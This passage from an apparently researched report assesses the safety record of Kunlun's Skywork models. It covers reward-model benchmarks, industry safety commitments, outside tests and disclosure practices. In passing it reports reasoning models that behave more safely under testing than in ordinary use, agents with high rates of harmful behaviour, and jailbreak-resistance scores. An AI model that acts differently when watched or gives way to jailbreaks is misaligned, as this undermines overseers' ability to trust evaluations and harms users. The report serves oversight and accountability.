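| 2024, 27 billion, first release | 92.0 | 94.2 | – |
| 2024, 27 billion, cleaned data | 93.0 | 96.9 | 59.9 |
| V2, 0.6 billion | – | 84.4 | 69.1 |
| V2, 8 billion (Llama) | – | 96.7 | 82.8 |
| V2, 8 billion (Llama), extra data | – | 97.3 | 86.6 |

Kunlun made the "cleaned" versions because RewardBench's maintainers warned that about 5,000 of Kunlun's training prompts might overlap with the test. Kunlun's researchers had seen how much this can matter in 2023, when Wei and colleagues raised an unfinished Skywork model's score on a school mathematics test from 6.9 to 40.7 by training it on a small amount of material similar to the test. The safety scores of the cleaned versions went up after the team removed the overlapping prompts, so the overlap does not explain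 the good results.

Which models rank as safer depends on the benchmark. The cleaned 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 scores more than 12 points higher than the smallest V2 model on RewardBench v2, but 9 points lower on RMB. A single safety score, even one above 95%, is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model would perform on a different set of requests.

Kunlun's models held first and seventh place on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. In the V2 report, Liu and colleagues wrote that their best models outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Neither result shows where the models stand in December 2026, because newer systems have since replaced the ones they were compared with, such as Claude Opus 4.

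For V2, the team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the main models on 26 million of them. The report's breakdown by task has no safety category, so it is unclear how many pairs concern safety. More than 95% of the pairs are in English and about 2.5% are in Chinese. High scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle the politically banned content that Chinese regulators care about most, particularly when the request is in Chinese.

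The V2 team also checked the data for personal information. An automated scan flagged about 28,000 items, or 0.07%, and most of the more sensitive ones contained indirect details such as age or gender. This safeguard protects the people in the data but doesn't limit what a model will do for its users.

### Why ranking is not refusal

A reward model compares answers but does not write them. If every answer a chatbot drafts to a harmful request is harmful, even a perfect reward model will pick the least bad one. To block that answer, the developer would need to set a minimum score below which the chatbot refuses, and the training loss does not provide one.

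A reward model can also shape a chatbot during training, but only if the developer uses it and the training prompts include harmful requests. In 2024 Liu and colleagues held back some improved versions for further testing in "our RLHF pipeline", Kunlun's process for training models on human preferences. This suggests that Kunlun meant to use its reward models on its own systems, but it does not show that Tiangong or any other deployed product was trained with them.

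Even a reward model that ranks 97% of test pairs correctly gives some bad answers high scores, and training can push a chatbot towards those answers. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper reports that once scores on the original RewardBench passed about 80, further gains often failed to carry over to other benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues used the V2 reward models to train two open chatbots, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared them with versions trained with older reward models. The new versions did better, with the Llama chatbot's average score rising from 34.4 to 40.9, but all the tests measured how well the chatbots followed instructions and held a conversation. The team does not report sending the chatbots the same set of harmful requests before and after training and counting the refusals, which would have helped show whether the training affected safety. The ethics statement instead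 encourages users to "conduct thorough safety evaluations" of their own.

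## Industry commitments, outside tests and frontier-risk disclosure

### The Seoul and AIIA commitments

Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would handle severe risks from its most capable models, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. A company that can't stay below them must not develop or deploy the model. The commitments set no numerical thresholds, so each company chooses its own.

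Zhipu, a Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16. The UK government added four companies on 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025): Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's page of the same name (2024) lists that as its latest update, and CAICT also counted 20 signatories in September 2025. Kunlun is not a signatory. MiniMax and 01.AI are useful comparisons because their businesses overlap with Kunlun's. MiniMax makes character chatbots, as Kunlun does with Linky, and 01.AI specialises in open-source language models.

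A Chinese set of promises followed on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The alliance is an industry body that works closely with CAICT, which drafted the text. Signatories promise to set up a safety team under a named leader, to red-team models before releasing or updating them, and to tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks. They also promise to protect data and infrastructure and to research the safety of newer systems such as agents. One clause calls for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which would apply directly to Skywork's open weights.

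Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, called the commitments the strongest collective position yet from China's AI industry. It also noted that they have no binding enforcement and put less emphasis than the Seoul text on defining critical risk thresholds. CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams. That July, 18 companies published accounts of their practice.

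Kunlun is not among the first 17 signatories, whether as Kunlun, Skywork, Tiangong or Singularity AI. But CAICT counted 22 by January 2026, so Kunlun could be one of the five that joined later. The best place to check would be CAICT's website where signatories disclose their practices.

A third text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, appeared on 26 July 2025. It builds on the AIIA promises and adds international cooperation and the prevention of AI misuse in high-risk settings. The published framework lists no companies as signatories.

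| Commitments | Date | Signatories | Kunlun's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 21 May 2024, list updated 7 February 2025 | 16, later 20 | Not on the list |
| AIIA | 24 December 2024 | 17, later 22 | Not among the first 17; unconfirmed for the other five |
| CnAISDA framework | 26 July 2025 | None named in the text | Unknown |

Neither list of signatories shows which companies the organisers invited or which declined. Kunlun may have refused to sign, or it may not have been invited.

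A web search in December 2026 did not find Kunlun named as a member of any safety or standards body. Membership would be weaker evidence than signing a commitment, since a member need not promise anything about its own models. Kunlun's absence from CnAISDA's founding members is uninformative, because they are all universities, research laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. Its absence from the drafting groups for TC260's content tests is slightly informative, since other companies took part.

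### Kunlun's statements on severe risk

A web search in December 2026 found no frontier safety framework from Kunlun, no named safety team, and no evaluation of whether its models could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape human control. The search is weakest as evidence that Kunlun has no safety team, because many companies have staff who do this work without a public title. It is stronger evidence that Kunlun has no framework, because companies write frameworks partly to show them to outsiders.

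The search also found no statement on severe AI risk by Zhou Yahui, Fang Han or Yan Shuicheng, who have led Kunlun or its research, though it could easily have missed an interview or speech in Chinese. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), only Z.ai's leadership had signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no signatories at all, so the apparent silence of Kunlun's leaders is not unusual.

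### Outside tests

The December 2026 search found no independent safety test that included a Skywork model. The search did not cover CAICT's full lists of test results, and it could have missed an academic paper that tested Skywork among dozens of other models. The closest match is RewardBench, which includes Kunlun's reward models but not its chatbots.

Kunlun has had opportunities to take part in Chinese tests. AIIA runs a safety benchmark that covers content security, data security and ethics, and CAICT describes versions for models that interpret images and models that generate them, both of which Kunlun makes. CAICT also invited companies to register their models for evaluations in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to the newsletter ChinAI (2026). Because companies choose whether to enter, a missing result would not show that a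 model had failed, though the developer may have stayed away because it expected a poor score.

CAICT's agent tests are more relevant to what Kunlun now sells. Another issue of ChinAI (2026) summarises the results for the second quarter of 2026. The agents mostly kept their content within the rules, apart from some hallucination, but showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. An agent can therefore do well on the kind of test Chinese regulators emphasise and still act harmfully. The summary does not name the agents, so these results can't be applied to Kunlun's.

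More state testing is coming. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. If they require developers to take part, outsiders may no longer have to rely on Kunlun to volunteer for testing.

Commercial testers have concentrated on better-known Chinese models. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports results from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Holistic AI measured the share of responses that were safe and how often a model withstood a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass its safeguards.

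| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |

The ranking covers 2025 models and is out of date, but the differences between models are still informative. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen 3 VL 32B have about the same number of parameters, yet one resisted 32% of jailbreaks and the other 84%. R1V3's size and country of origin are therefore not enough to predict how well it resists them.

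### How other Chinese developers compare

Kunlun's lack of published tests is normal for the Chinese industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story on the count, gives these figures:

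- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model.
- Nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had the result at or before launch.
- 813 (about 95%) had no safety disclosure.

That leaves 13 releases with some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. The companies may have run private tests on any of the 857. Kunlun was not among the nine developers counted, which were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

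Kunlun's score would have depended on what counts as a safety result. At least seven of its reward models have published safety scores, equal to about 9% of the 81 models on its Hugging Face page in March 2026. If those scores count, Kunlun would look better than the nine leaders. The Skywork reports discussed earlier would add nothing to its total if only tests of a model's own responses to harmful requests count. China Economic Review does not explain which rule SemiAnalysis used, or whether it counted different sizes of one model separately.

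Signing commitments has not guaranteed publication. Seven of the nine developers were among AIIA's first 17 signatories, with ByteDance represented by its cloud company, Volcano Engine. They did not necessarily break their commitments, since many of the 857 releases came before December 2024, and the AIIA text requires companies to test models and describe their risks, but not to publish scores. Still, their record suggests that outsiders would have learned fairly little about Skywork if Kunlun had signed.

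Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, presented the Chinese commitments as a sign of convergence, but disclosure has converged less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between its top three companies and a second tier of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It found major gaps in the second tier's risk-assessment disclosure, safety frameworks and governance, including whistleblowing policies. The index did not rate Kunlun, but if Kunlun were only as open as the leading Chinese companies, it would still fall well short of the best practice abroad.

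### Moonshot's limits on hacking

Moonshot shows that a Chinese developer of open weights can disclose more. On 24 October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

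Moonshot also measured the effect of the restrictions with an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restrictions therefore doubled the shortfall from a perfect score, but the model was still good at hacking and better than its predecessor. Someone with the weights and suitable data could probably train some of the missing skill back in.

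The safeguard is modest, but the disclosure is useful because Moonshot identified a danger, described its response and reported the score with and without the change. It also published this before the scheduled release date for the weights, when outsiders could still object. None of the Skywork reports discussed earlier includes such a comparison for any kind of misuse. Moonshot was not among AIIA's first 17 signatories or Seoul's 20 either, so a company can disclose this information without signing a commitment.

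Kunlun may soon have a commercial reason to follow Moonshot. In October 2026 China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal was still a draft open to public comment when ChinaTechNews.com described it. Kunlun earns almost all its revenue abroad, so it would need to know whether the final rules covered its agents or open weights.

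### Whether Kunlun's models are too small to matter

The best defence of Kunlun is that its models are too small and too far behind the frontier to pose severe risks. Much of this argument is right, although the December 2026 search found no evidence that Kunlun has made it.

The Seoul commitments apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. R1V3 has 38 billion parameters, roughly one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Kunlun built it on another developer's model. A criminal looking for an open model to help with hacking would do better with Kimi, so R1V3 probably adds very little to the risk of hacking. A long framework for R1V3 with thresholds for biological weapons would do little for safety. Still, companies behind the frontier can sign the commitments, as Samsung, Naver and IBM did.

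Size is also only a rough guide to how a model behaves. CAICT cites research in which reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters behaved more safely during testing than in ordinary use. R1V3's size is within that range, which does not show that it behaves the same way but makes the possibility worth considering.

Kunlun's use of other developers' models is a weaker defence, because further training can change how a model responds to harmful requests. CAICT points out that companies building on open models often know little about the original data and parameters, and can only add safeguards afterwards. Kunlun faces this problem when it builds on InternVL, as does anyone who builds on Kunlun's Skywork models.

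The defence is weakest for Kunlun's agents, because the harm an agent can do depends on its access as well as its capability. CAICT warns that some agent frameworks trust requests from the local machine by default without checking who sent them, which can let an attacker take control. Even a mediocre model with access to someone's files could do real damage through such a flaw, though Kunlun's sandbox for its browser agent might limit it. The defence also doesn't cover Linky, because a companion app can make a lonely user dependent on it without a frontier model.

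Kunlun also says that one of its aims is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. This is weak evidence about its current models, since ambitious aims help attract investors and staff. But a company with that aim should be able to explain in a page what level of capability would make it start testing for severe risks.

For R1V3, a proportionate disclosure would be its refusal rate on harmful requests, alongside InternVL-38B's.
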